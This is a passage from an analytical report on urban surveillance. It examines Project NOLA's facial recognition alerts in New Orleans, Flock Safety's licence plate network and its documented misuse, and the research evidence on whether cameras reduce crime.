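Three days before the Post's story, ten prisoners escaped from the New Orleans jail. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) gives Project NOLA's account of the search. The state police sent Project NOLA the escapees' details at 10:35 that morning. In less than ten minutes, its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter, and its alert led to the arrest of one. The city's pause did not prevent this because Project NOLA was still sending alerts to state and federal agencies.

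The search for the escaped prisoners is the best evidence for the network. Ten minutes of automatic matching did what might have taken officers hours of watching video, and the men were dangerous enough that the delay could have mattered. The search was also unusually easy to justify, because the police knew exactly whom they were looking for and the state had a clear right to lock them up again. A law could allow live searches for escaped prisoners without allowing a charity to track people it has chosen itself.

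Some people who work under the cameras want more of them. Tim Blake, who owns the Three Legged Dog bar in the French Quarter, has a face-matching camera above his door and another inside that uses thermal vision to spot hidden guns. He told NPR that he and his staff feel safer and that people behave better when they are being watched. Biometric Update also reports public support for looser rules on police use of the technology. Police and city officials have credited the network with helping to reduce crime in New Orleans, which had the country's highest homicide rate as recently as 2022.

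Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a government one because it depends on volunteers, who can unplug their cameras if they lose trust in him. He asks the police for a case number with each facial recognition request, and in late 2025 he was planning a website to show how many requests he received and from which agencies. He also refuses to let the police run their own searches, to protect privacy.

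These safeguards depend on Lagarde, who could change them at any time. The power to unplug a camera also does little to protect passersby, since the bar owner who holds it may be happy with a camera that wrongly flags them. Zac Shoulders, a visitor from Houston, told NPR that he cared most about who controlled the list, because voters can hold a city responsible for it but not a charity. Kirkpatrick, who strongly supports live facial recognition, made a similar point: "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

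### The attempt to change the ordinance

After the police ignored the rules, council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green proposed loosening them rather than punishing the police. The ordinance they introduced in 2025 would have allowed the police and authorised outside groups to scan live video for faces, as long as they filed reports. It would have made New Orleans the first American city to formally approve such a programme.

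Civil liberties groups objected that the proposal went well beyond what Project NOLA had been doing. The ACLU of Louisiana warned that it would allow face scanning across the whole city whenever a police supervisor decided it would "assist in the investigation" of a listed crime, and that the list would grow to include identity theft and pickpocketing. The group argued that after a single purse-snatching at a protest, officers could identify everyone there while supposedly looking for the thief. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), written for the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, concluded that police who had failed to follow modest restrictions should lose the technology altogether.

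Immigration enforcement was another worry. The proposal banned facial recognition used solely for that purpose, but an officer could name a second purpose, and state and federal agencies don't have to follow city ordinances. The same concern has stalled Kirkpatrick's preferred solution, a network owned by the city. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that federal or state authorities could take over a system the city had built. This is a good argument against a city network, but it does little to justify the current arrangement, because Project NOLA already sends matches to federal agencies without a court order or a public record.

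The council postponed its vote several times. In August 2025 Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance. His campaign later said more study was needed, including of a new state law on federal immigration enforcement. The council never voted on the ordinance, and the 2022 rules remained in place.

By December 2025 the New Orleans Police Department was inviting public comment on a draft revision to its manual, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, which drops the manual's ban on using facial recognition as a surveillance tool. The draft would let officers use the technology to find missing people, people with arrest warrants and, with a lieutenant's approval, suspects in any of the crimes it lists. It would also let "authorized entities" run the searches under a written agreement, which would give Project NOLA a way to work with the police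 again.

Parts of the draft are stricter than the current policy. The draft forbids an arrest based only on a face match and a witness's choice from a line-up, because if the software picks out a lookalike, the witness is more likely to choose the same wrong person. But a police manual can't override a city ordinance, so adopting the draft would not by itself make live alerts legal.

### What happened after the pause

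The pause did not end Project NOLA's tips to police. Lagarde told NPR in December 2025 that the group knew whom the city's police were looking for and sent them "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted one of those people. Such a tip affects the person spotted in much the same way as an alert in the app.

Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were also still asking for help. According to Stanley, they were sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to find as late as November 2025. In one email that month, Lagarde told a detective he believed he would soon be able to switch Project NOLA "back on" for the department, and in the next sentence said he had reactivated her account. Another officer wanted video of a robbery suspect, who was already in custody, wearing a particular bag before the robbery. That could be ordinary detective work, but the same method would let an officer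 search a month of anyone's movements for something to charge them with.

Wollenweber filed a complaint against the officers who had sent photographs. The police dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA to search did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. On that reading, the police could avoid every safeguard in the ordinance by having someone else run the software.

Wollenweber also found serious security problems. Project NOLA had shared videos of suspects through Google Drive folders that anyone with the link could open. He said that most cameras had predictable passwords and that staff had shared accounts for years. As in São Paulo, shared accounts make a search log much less useful.

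Project NOLA could not control what happened to its video once the city had a copy. In September 2025 Lagarde complained that someone at City Hall had given the network's footage of a crime scene to the producers of *Homicide Squad*, a reality television programme. He asked the council to ban this kind of sharing, but it put off a decision.

Stanley concluded in April 2026 that police use of the system was probably continuing, though the emails he relied on end in November 2025. Current Affairs reported in August 2026 that new cameras were still going up. As of December 2026, no public record shows that the council has approved the live alerts or that the police have formally resumed them. It is unclear whether anyone has sued Project NOLA or the police over the alerts.

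### Why nobody knows how many matches were wrong

No published account names anyone whom police wrongly stopped because of a Project NOLA alert. That is weak evidence that the system is accurate, because the alerts are gone, the police have published no review, and the people stopped may never have learned why an officer approached them.

Lagarde told NPR that Project NOLA gets hundreds of matches on a busy day, which is more than the total number of arrests it had claimed in about two years. Many of the matches could still be correct, because one person may pass a dozen cameras in an evening on Bourbon Street, and Lagarde watches some people whom no agency wants to arrest. Nobody can calculate an error rate without a record of which matches staff or officers rejected.

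Project NOLA has not published the figures needed for even a rough estimate of how many false alerts its network produces. If each of the 200 cameras scanned 1,000 faces a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the network would produce 20 false alerts daily. At the false alert rate London's police reported for 2025, it would produce about two every three days. Lagarde describes the software only as a proprietary "mashup of multiple algorithms", so outsiders can't look up its error rates in NIST's tests, including those for black women.

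Critics of the network often cite Randal Reid, a black man from Georgia who spent nearly a week in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. His case did not involve Project NOLA's live alerts, but it shows how human checks can miss a false match. The checks on the live alerts were much weaker than those in the 2022 policy.

### Where a person could complain

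No known law gave people scanned by Project NOLA the right to complain to a privacy regulator. The United States has no national data protection authority, and the Federal Trade Commission has little power over genuine charities. The city's ordinance restricts the police, not Project NOLA. The ACLU of Louisiana's *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* warned in 2022 that nothing in the ordinance guaranteed that the public would learn of violations or that victims would have a remedy.

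Someone arrested after an alert could still challenge the surveillance in court. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location from mobile phone records, and a lawyer could argue that tracking a person's face across a city is just as intrusive. But the Constitution restrains the government rather than private groups, so the court would first have to decide whether Project NOLA had acted on behalf of the police. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that the arrangement looked like a "shell game" for avoiding legal responsibility.

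Someone who was scanned by the cameras but not arrested could complain to the police department about its officers, as Wollenweber did. The department would again decide whether its own officers had "used" facial recognition.

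## Flock Safety: a national licence plate network and its search records

Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, runs the largest vehicle surveillance database in the United States. The network had more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states in August 2026, according to Watford (2026), a reporter for the news service Stateline. Flock's system logs police searches, so outsiders can study it far more easily than Project NOLA, whose alerts nobody kept. Reporters and campaigners have used the logs to find searches for immigrants, protesters and a woman who had had an abortion.

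### How one customer searches another's cameras

Police departments, towns, shops and residents' associations lease the cameras from Flock. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Hewitt, a small Texas city near Waco, leases 21 for $48,000 a year, about $2,300 each, and that a state grant covers four-fifths of the bill. Home Depot and Lowe's have Flock cameras at their stores in Waco, and Walmart helped pay for the police cameras in nearby Bellmead.

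The software records the plate, make, model and colour of every passing vehicle, the time and place, and details such as dents and bumper stickers. An officer without a plate number can therefore search in ordinary words for a blue Toyota Corolla with bumper stickers. Another function, Convoy, finds vehicles that travel together. Any user can put a plate on a shareable "custom hotlist" without linking it to a crime, much as Vumacam's subscribers can with their private lists.

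Much of the system's value comes from departments sharing their cameras. A department that joins Flock's "national lookup" can search the cameras of every other department that has joined, without a warrant, and some searches cover more than 7,000 camera networks at once. A town that leases ten cameras can therefore search tens of thousands. In exchange, officers elsewhere in the country can look up where the town's residents drive.

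Police can point to cases where the cameras clearly helped. In Hewitt, officers put a domestic violence suspect's car on a hotlist because the victim had a protective order against him, and an alert let them intervene when he approached her home. It is harder to establish whether the cameras reduce crime overall.

### What a search log holds

For each search, Flock's system prompts an officer to enter a reason, a case number or both, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. The log stores that entry along with who searched, when, and how many networks and cameras the search covered. A department's records also include searches that outside agencies ran on its cameras, so one city's log can show what police in other states were looking for.

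Public records laws let outsiders request these logs from police departments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used such requests to collect records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. That is more than 35,000 searches a day, far too many to check by hand. EFF describes the records in *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader).

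The reasons officers enter in the logs often don't explain their searches. The Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, is suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras and examined Norfolk's searches during the case. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. Any count of searches for a particular purpose that relies on the logged reasons is therefore a minimum, because an officer can hide the purpose by typing "inv".

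### Searches for immigrants, protesters and an abortion patient

In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, had no contract with Flock. But the news site 404 Media found that local police had searched the network for immigration purposes, and took this as a sign that ICE was getting access through them. Several of the police agencies were in Texas, according to the Texas news site The Barbed Wire (2025). City of Berkeley (2026) reports that in July, police in Berkeley, California, found in their own audit that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection, the federal border agency).

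Federal agencies sometimes obtained data despite being blocked. The education news site The 74 found that immigration agents had obtained a Houston school district's data through out-of-state police departments that the district shared it with. Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI-powered city cameras are sounding new privacy alarms* reports that the border agency also gained access to more than 80,000 Flock cameras. The logs don't show how many of these searches led to a deportation, and a search marked "ICE" could also concern a drug smuggler.

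The abortion search took place in Johnson County, Texas, in 2025. The sheriff said the woman's family was worried about her safety, but records obtained by EFF show that her partner had reported her to the sheriff's office two weeks after she took pills to end a pregnancy. Prosecutors later charged him with domestic violence against her. Deputies recorded that they were responding to the death of a "non-viable fetus" and collected evidence the partner had put together, including photographs and the envelope the pills came in.

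An official then searched the plate database twice, with the note "had an abortion, search for female". The first search covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks. The second evidently covered many more, since the Institute for Justice puts the number of cameras in the case at 83,000. Many of those cameras would have been in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that leased them had no say in the search. EFF points out that scores of other entries in the logs give only "investigation" as the reason. If the official had typed that, the logs would not have shown that the search concerned an abortion.

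More than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran hundreds of searches related to protests, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. EFF linked 19 agencies to searches around the "No Kings" marches of June and October 2025, which opposed what the marchers saw as government overreach. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches that year.

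The logs show that nothing in the system stopped an officer who wanted to use Flock to identify demonstrators, but they don't show that American police routinely do so. Even 1,000 protest searches would be fewer than one in 10,000 of those EFF collected, and some may have concerned real crimes, such as a driver hitting a marcher.

Hundreds of other searches are much harder to defend. EFF found that more than 80 agencies used slurs or stereotyped terms for Romani people in these searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered such terms six times while using the Convoy function. When an officer gives an ethnic group as the reason for a search, that is good evidence the officer had no better reason.

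### Officers who tracked people they knew

The most extreme known case is in Lufkin, a city of about 34,000 people in East Texas. In August 2026 an officer who had worked there for 11 years was arrested and faced 100 felony counts of misusing official information. He allegedly tracked 11 people for more than a year, according to Jalopnik's *Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras* (2026). The Institute for Justice reports that he allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew, which would average about 27 searches a day over a single year.

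Lufkin's police had only seven Flock cameras in September 2025, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Lufkin Police Department*. If the officer's searches included other agencies' cameras, he could have tracked his former girlfriend outside Lufkin too. The department began an audit only after learning of possible problems, which suggests nobody had been reading the search log. It has since disabled its cameras and put a second officer on leave.

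In Katy, near Houston, prosecutors charged a former officer with stalking his ex-wife between November 2024 and April 2025. He allegedly used Flock and hid a tracking device on her car, according to KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026). Unlike attaching the device, searching Flock for her plate would not have required him to go near her car.

The consequences for officers have varied widely. The Fort Bend figures below come from ABC13 Houston's *Fort Bend County Sheriff's Office lieutenant admits to improper use* (2026), and the rest come from the Institute for Justice.

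| Place | Searches, alleged or admitted | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lufkin, Texas | More than 10,000 | 100 felony counts |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands, for a former fiancée's plate | Fired after a reporter asked about it |
| Fort Bend County, Texas | 189, for two plates over four years | Lieutenant admitted improper use |
| Deer Park, Texas | 165, for one plate over several months | Suspended for 10 days and reassigned |
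| Colleton County, South Carolina | 62, for a spouse and others | Fired |
| Hall County, Georgia | 10, for a co-worker without access | Resigned |

By September 2026 the institute's database listed 197 incidents, nearly all of the recent ones involving Flock. The total includes wrongful stops as well as misuse, and each officer is counted separately, so five officers suspended together in DeKalb County, Georgia, count as five incidents. Some officers had only looked up themselves. The Washington Post counted only officers charged with or accused of unauthorised use and found nearly 50, many of whom had allegedly tracked partners or relatives (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*).

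The remedy depends on whether the fault lies with the officers or the system. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen private "curiosity searches", because older police databases had the same problem. Fradella (2026), in *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System’s Architecture*, puts much of the blame on the design. The two views are compatible, because a department that knows some officers will misuse a system is making a design choice when it gives every officer access to months of other people's movements. Police have long misused driver records to find addresses, but those records don't show where a woman parked last night.

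### When the alert is wrong

By late July 2026 the Institute for Justice had identified 27 cases in nine states in which Flock's system flagged the wrong car, according to The Texas Tribune. In more than one of these cases, officers with guns drawn surrounded an innocent driver.

A correctly read plate can have the same result. In August, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint on a motorway because an alert linked her car to a homicide. Police in neighbouring Milwaukee no longer wanted the car, but an employee there had failed to remove the alert, Watford reports. Newell said police had already stopped her at gunpoint earlier that week and that she was now afraid to drive. If the same alert caused both stops, nobody deleted it after the first.

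Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that an alert is only a lead and that an officer must confirm the plate by eye before acting. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026), he puts the error rate at fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts. Confirming the plate can catch misreadings, but it would not have helped Newell, because her plate did match the alert. The Brookfield officers would have had to call Milwaukee before drawing their guns.

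The error rate has a similar gap because it includes only reported mistakes, and a police department's outdated entry may not count as an error by Flock. Without the total number of alerts, the rate also gives little indication of how many drivers are affected. At 100 million alerts a year, for example, it would still allow for up to 900 reported errors.

Some mistakes come from how officers interpret plate reader results. An officer in Colorado accused a woman of stealing a package because a Flock camera had supposedly placed her at the scene, but even an accurate plate reading can only show that a car drove past.

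### Security faults

In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines reported that someone standing at a Flock camera could press its button in a certain sequence to switch on a wireless connection and then take control of the device. That December, 404 Media reported that at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which film people as well as vehicles, were streaming to the open internet without a password.

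Exploiting the first fault requires a person at the pole, which makes it impractical for watching a whole city. A stolen police password is more dangerous because it could open the shared database from anywhere. Flock did not require two-factor authentication for every login until the beginning of August 2026, nine years after its launch. Before then, a stranger with an officer's password could have searched under that officer's name, as in São Paulo. The company also hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to review its products and opened a channel for researchers to report faults.

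### Do customers control who searches their cameras?

Flock usually answers complaints about sharing by saying that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". The clearest counterexample is Mountain View, California. According to the City of Berkeley, a "statewide lookup" setting had been on for 29 of Mountain View's 30 cameras since they were installed, without Mountain View's knowledge, and more than 250 agencies had run about 600,000 unauthorised searches in over a year. Mountain View's police chief shut down all the cameras in February 2026, and the council unanimously ended the contract three weeks later.

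Most of those 600,000 searches were probably not aimed at Mountain View, since a statewide search covers every connected city, but the city had not agreed to any of them. Control over a sharing setting is of little use to customers who don't know it is on. In Pflugerville, Texas, hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access, which came to light only after a resident made a public records request. In August 2025, an audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by giving the border agency access.

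### Do reasons, filters and audits stop misuse?

Flock responded to the early findings by controlling what officers enter when they search. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Colwell told Californian agencies that a search containing a blocked keyword would return none of their data and that, from December 2025, every search would require an offence type from a menu. EFF had already explained that such filters work only if officers describe their searches honestly.

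The menu of offences may even make misuse harder to detect because it records less information than the old logs did. Officers revealed misuse in those logs by writing "ICE", "protest" or an ethnic slur in their own words.

In August 2026, with dozens of officers accused of misuse, Langley announced a larger set of changes. Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven, and said detectives could keep particular records longer as evidence. It also gave customers a filter to choose the offences for which outside agencies may search their cameras. By the end of the year, Flock plans to require a case code for every police search except in emergencies, and to make every police customer use an auditing tool.

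The shorter retention period protects people best against searches of their past, but Langley reports that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. Existing customers also keep their current periods, and Flock Safety states that the new default does not apply to private customers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an agency can still keep records for up to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body. Watford reports that the ACLU recommended 48 hours. A seven-day limit would also do little to stop someone who searches every day, as the Lufkin officer allegedly did, because he would see new records before they expired.

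Officers can also get around case codes by reusing the number of a real case, as EFF warned in 2025. According to Techlicious, a consumer technology site, the auditing tool, Audit Assistance, can flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, so it should catch some of this misuse.

Audit Assistance has produced the best results of any Flock safeguard. About a third of customers adopted it voluntarily after its launch in April 2026. It helped expose the deputies in Bibb County, Georgia, and the six police employees whom Savannah fired in August. At least 20 officers in Georgia faced discipline or charges over their use of Flock in the year to July, and Atlanta News First partly attributed a sudden rise in cases to the tool.

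These cases show that the tool catches some offenders, but nobody can tell how many it misses. Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, wants an independent test before anyone relies on it. A tool that looks for unusual activity should flag 10,000 searches, but it may well miss something like the Fort Bend lieutenant's 148 searches for one plate over four years, about three a month.

The tool also depends on the people who receive its warnings. When it locks out a user, an administrator at the same department reviews the case. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) reports that internal investigators at the University of Georgia's police department found 85 unauthorised searches by an IT employee who had administrative access himself. Some of the searches concerned a hit-and-run involving his wife. Reviewing searches also takes time. In Hall County, the sheriff's office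 reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85, some of which turned out to be part of homicide and stolen vehicle investigations.

Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the August changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for. He wants searches to require a warrant from a judge. That requirement would stop most searches made for personal reasons, since few officers would lie to a judge to find out where a girlfriend had been. It would also slow urgent searches, so a workable rule would need an exception for emergencies and someone outside the police to check how often officers used it.

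### Cancelled contracts

Many towns have left Flock rather than wait for better safeguards. Counts of these departures differ because they cover different periods and use different definitions. The count by the national broadcaster NPR, reported in Michigan Public (2026), runs up to February. TechSpot, a technology news site, quotes Brian Hofer of the privacy group Secure Justice, and Institute for Justice (2026) keeps a list that covers all makers of plate readers.

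| Source of the count | Period | Places |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | January 2025 to February 2026 | At least 30 cancelled or switched off cameras |
| DeFlock, a campaign group | January to mid-August 2026 | More than 50 cancelled, suspended, rejected or switched off |
| Hofer | January to late August 2026 | 165 cancellations |
| Institute for Justice | Up to October 2026 | 284 cancelled contracts |

The institute leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier. Cancelling a Flock contract doesn't always mean fewer plate readers, because other companies sell similar ones. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that some cities, including Dunwoody, Georgia, have kept Flock despite the controversy.

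Flock told TechSpot that new city partnerships had outnumbered departures by about ten to one in 2026, but didn't give the number of new customers. Given Hofer's count of 165 cancellations, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in under eight months, which seems high for a company with 5,000 to 6,000 communities in total. In December Flock cut 391 jobs, 28% of its workforce, after growing more slowly than it had expected. The backlash may have contributed to the slowdown.

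Leaving Flock's network can be difficult. Cambridge, Massachusetts, switched off and removed its 16 cameras in October 2025. A month later, according to the City of Cambridge (2025), Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge because nobody had cancelled an old work order. Hughes (2026) reported in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer, Keeps Cameras In Service*, published in November 2026, that police departments were unplugging or removing cameras themselves after Flock had ignored requests to take them down. Officials in Millcreek, Utah, found a Flock camera on city property and removed it after they could not work out who had installed it or who had access.

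### State laws, lawsuits and the pause in Texas

At least 28 states have laws that expressly cover plate readers, according to State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State* (2026), which cites a national association of state legislatures. These laws help when someone checks whether they are being followed. Henrico County, Virginia, took away its fire marshals' access to Flock after an internal review, because state law did not allow them to use it. The Illinois audit was also a means of enforcing a state law.

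California favours privacy laws, but its legislature has failed five times to regulate the cameras, most recently in 2026, according to *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (Johnson, 2026). Lawmakers in Washington state debated a bill to ban immigration searches and the collection of plate data around certain health care facilities. In Pennsylvania, members of both parties announced a bill that would let people sue if misuse harmed them. A right to sue could matter more than another rule on data retention, because victims have no regulator to act for them.

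Republicans in Congress have also proposed restrictions. A bill from Keith Self of Texas would require federal agencies to get a warrant before they use Flock's data. It would not have applied to the Lufkin officer or the Johnson County sheriff, who worked for local agencies.

The Institute for Justice has sued Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, in federal court, arguing that plate surveillance without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Anyone on the pavement can read a number plate, which makes the claim harder to win, but the institute says pooled records reveal far more than a single sighting. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about phone location records in *Carpenter*.

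In 2023 the Texas legislature added $1 to the cost of car insurance to fight the theft of catalytic converters, exhaust parts that contain valuable metals. The Texas Tribune found that a state agency used at least $30 million of the money for Flock cameras. The agency awarded at least 95 grants, which paid for at least 3,200 cameras. Lawmakers told the newspaper that nobody had discussed such cameras before the vote.

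On 27 August 2026, as the Tribune was preparing to publish, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. He cited the Lufkin case in a radio interview the next morning. Dallas soon announced that it would cancel 321 cameras, according to the Washington Examiner's *Dallas shuts down hundreds of Flock cameras after Abbott pauses funding*. On 31 August, Florida banned Flock cameras from state highways.

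The Texas order restricts only funding, so a city can keep its cameras if it pays for them itself. The 3,200 cameras are about a quarter of the 13,000 or more that DeFlock estimates Texas has, according to The Texas Tribune. But the order should affect small places most, since a city like Hewitt would have to pay five times as much to keep the same cameras.

### What the logs made visible

Officers who tracked partners were usually caught because the victim reported them, often for other stalking as well. The Institute for Justice reviewed dozens of these cases in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* and found that only a few had first come to light through internal investigations. Once a victim had complained, the search log made the complaint much harder to dismiss. For example, 148 dated searches for a woman's plate are evidence to support her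 suspicion that her former boyfriend always knows where she is.

People whom police looked up for immigration enforcement or because of a protest had no former boyfriend to suspect of searching for them, and most will never learn of the search. Public records requests also do not cover the logs of private customers, such as shops and residents' associations that lease Flock cameras. If a shop manager looked up an employee's car, a reporter would have no right to see the record.

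The public knows about the Johnson County search because Flock's system logged it and EFF obtained the log. Without that record, the sheriff's explanation that the woman's family was worried about her might have been the only account.

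## Whether the cameras reduce crime

Everyone who runs these networks, except the Mexican criminal groups, justifies them mainly as a way to prevent or solve crime. The usual evidence is a count of arrests. Even an accurate count doesn't show that crime has fallen, since police can make more arrests in a year when robberies also rise.

### What owners and officials count

In 2024, Johannesburg's metropolitan police reported on 100 days of work with Vumacam. According to Daily Maverick's *Cam-do attitude*, they sent out 1,918 vehicles, which led to 94 arrests and 166 impounded vehicles. That is about one arrest for every 20 vehicles sent, and slightly less than one a day from some 6,000 camera feeds. The police also said that response times had fallen from 18 to 30 minutes to between five and ten. This may matter more than the arrests, because a patrol that arrives sooner might still catch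 the robber or help the victim. But extra patrol cars could explain part of the improvement.

Vumacam credited its cameras with 85 arrests and the apprehension of 97 vehicles during their first seven months in Sandton, a business district. When the Pulitzer Center asked how many of the arrests had led to convictions, Vumacam replied that it was "not privy" to that. Some of those arrested may have been innocent, and police might have caught some of the others without the cameras.

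São Paulo publishes the largest totals. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*, from October 2026, credits the system with returning 3,629 fugitives to prison and helping police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act. But a report cited by the news agency AFP, co-written by Amarilis Costa, director of the lawyers' network Liberdade, found that nearly all the arrests the city classified as "other", about half the total, were for unpaid child support. Jailing parents for unpaid support may get their children the money, but it won't prevent crimes such as muggings.

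Researcher Alan Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that the "prisonometer" outside the control centre was political marketing and had no effect on safety. The city called it a transparency measure.

São Paulo's government also claims that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. This is better evidence than an arrest count because it measures crime, but arrests of wanted robbers can't easily explain the fall. A 15% fall would mean about 1,500 fewer robberies a month. In the six months to November 2025, face alerts led guards to arrest 113 people wanted for robbery. Those arrests would account for the fall only if each person had been committing about 13 robberies a month. Otherwise, the cameras would have had to deter many other robbers to cause a fall that large.

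An early version of the claim relied on a simple before-and-after comparison, which can mislead. ABCD Jornal reported that robberies in the city fell from 10,035 in February 2024 to 8,458 in February 2025, or 15.7%. But 2024 was a leap year, so the fall per day was 12.7%. Carnival, which fills the streets with crowds, was also in February in 2024 but in March in 2025. Around Avenida Paulista, the city was by then combining its cameras with 376 guards on daily patrol, so even a real fall there could be due to the guards.

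Flock Safety made the boldest claim in 2024, when it announced that police used its technology to solve 10% of all reported crime in the United States, based on a study by its own employees. American police solve fewer than one in five of the main violent and property crimes reported to them, so at that rate Flock would have had a part in more than half of the cases they solved. Even if it did, detectives who looked up a plate may have had enough other evidence to solve the case without it.

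### Decades of research on ordinary cameras

To measure an effect on crime, researchers need a comparison area, a similar place without new cameras. Cities often install cameras after an unusually bad year, and crime would probably have fallen afterward even without them. Researchers also need to check nearby streets, in case offenders moved there.

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), funded by the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, is the main review of such studies. It combines 76 evaluations that compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in places with and without them. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) summarises the review's results as relative effects, where 1 means that the cameras made no difference. A relative effect of 1.14 means that if crime had stayed level in the areas with cameras,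 it would have risen by 14% in the comparison areas.

| Evaluations | Number | Relative effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 1.14 | 1.07 to 1.22 |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 | 1.05 to 2.39 |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.34 |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.32 |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 | 1.01 to 1.55 |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
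| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.18 |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 | 1.22 to 1.88 |

Gaffney and colleagues calculate that the overall result amounts to a fall in crime of about 10%, and the car park result to a fall of 39%. Estimates have shrunk as the evidence has grown. *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009), an earlier review, put the fall at 16% overall and 51% in car parks.

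The cameras in the review had no clear effect on violent crime, which people in Johannesburg and São Paulo fear most. Thieves who break into parked cars can move to another car park, but people in drunken fights are unlikely to check for cameras first. Armed robbers and hijackers plan their crimes, so they may respond more like car thieves, but the review's average for violent crime doesn't show whether they do.

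There is less evidence that cameras merely push crime into the next street. Only six of the 50 studies that could detect such a shift found one, according to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. Three of the 76 evaluations found a significant increase in crime. Cameras can raise police figures without causing crime, because they reveal more offences.

Whether anyone watches the cameras makes a big difference. Cameras that staff monitored live had a relative effect of 1.17, while those that only recorded had one of 1.02, which could easily be chance. This suggests that Vumacam and Smart Sampa, whose software sends alerts to staffed control rooms, are more likely to reduce crime than Hyderabad's policy of making thousands of shops keep recorders. But monitoring is of little use if staff can't act on what they see. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms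 where staff saw crimes happening and could only dial the public emergency number, with no priority over other callers. A Johannesburg firm with its own armed guards can send them instead.

These averages should be treated with caution. Gaffney and colleagues rate the 2019 review by Piza and colleagues as low quality, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in the individual studies. The results also varied widely between schemes. The evaluations followed crime for about 17 months on average, and Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) point out that short studies cannot show whether an effect lasts, fades or grows. Of the 76 evaluations, 58 came from Britain or the United States. The 2019 review searched for studies only up to 2017, before Vumacam or Smart Sampa existed.

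*Breaking Down UK Surveillance Levels* (Alger, 2026) reports that Comparitech, a technology website, found little correlation between the number of public cameras in a UK area and reductions in crime. This comparison adds little, because councils with more crime may buy more cameras, which could hide a real benefit.

Evidence from Latin America is scarcer but more favourable. In slides published by CAF, the region's development bank, the economist Santiago Tobón reports that a camera programme reduced violent crime by 25% to 27%, with no detectable effect on neighbouring areas. Arrests did not change detectably either, which suggests that the cameras deterred offenders and that counting arrests would not have measured the benefit.

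Tobón estimates that the programme deterred 670 crimes and cost $4.5 million, or about $6,700 per crime deterred. It was worth the money if the average crime cost society more than that. He cites an American estimate of $7,974 for a non-violent theft of property. The margin is small, and the same theft might cost less in a poorer country, but preventing even a few murders would make the programme well worth its cost.

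### Plate readers and facial recognition

Studies of ordinary cameras can't show what automated recognition adds. Two randomised experiments with number-plate readers come closest to measuring this, but both are old and tested readers mounted on police cars.

*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2012) describes an experiment in Mesa in which a specialist police unit patrolled randomly chosen routes, sometimes with plate readers and sometimes checking plates by hand. The readers helped officers scan far more plates and find more stolen cars, but vehicle theft did not fall on the routes where they were used. It fell briefly where officers checked plates by hand, perhaps because thieves noticed the officers. The readers would have looked successful by the measures that Vumacam publishes.

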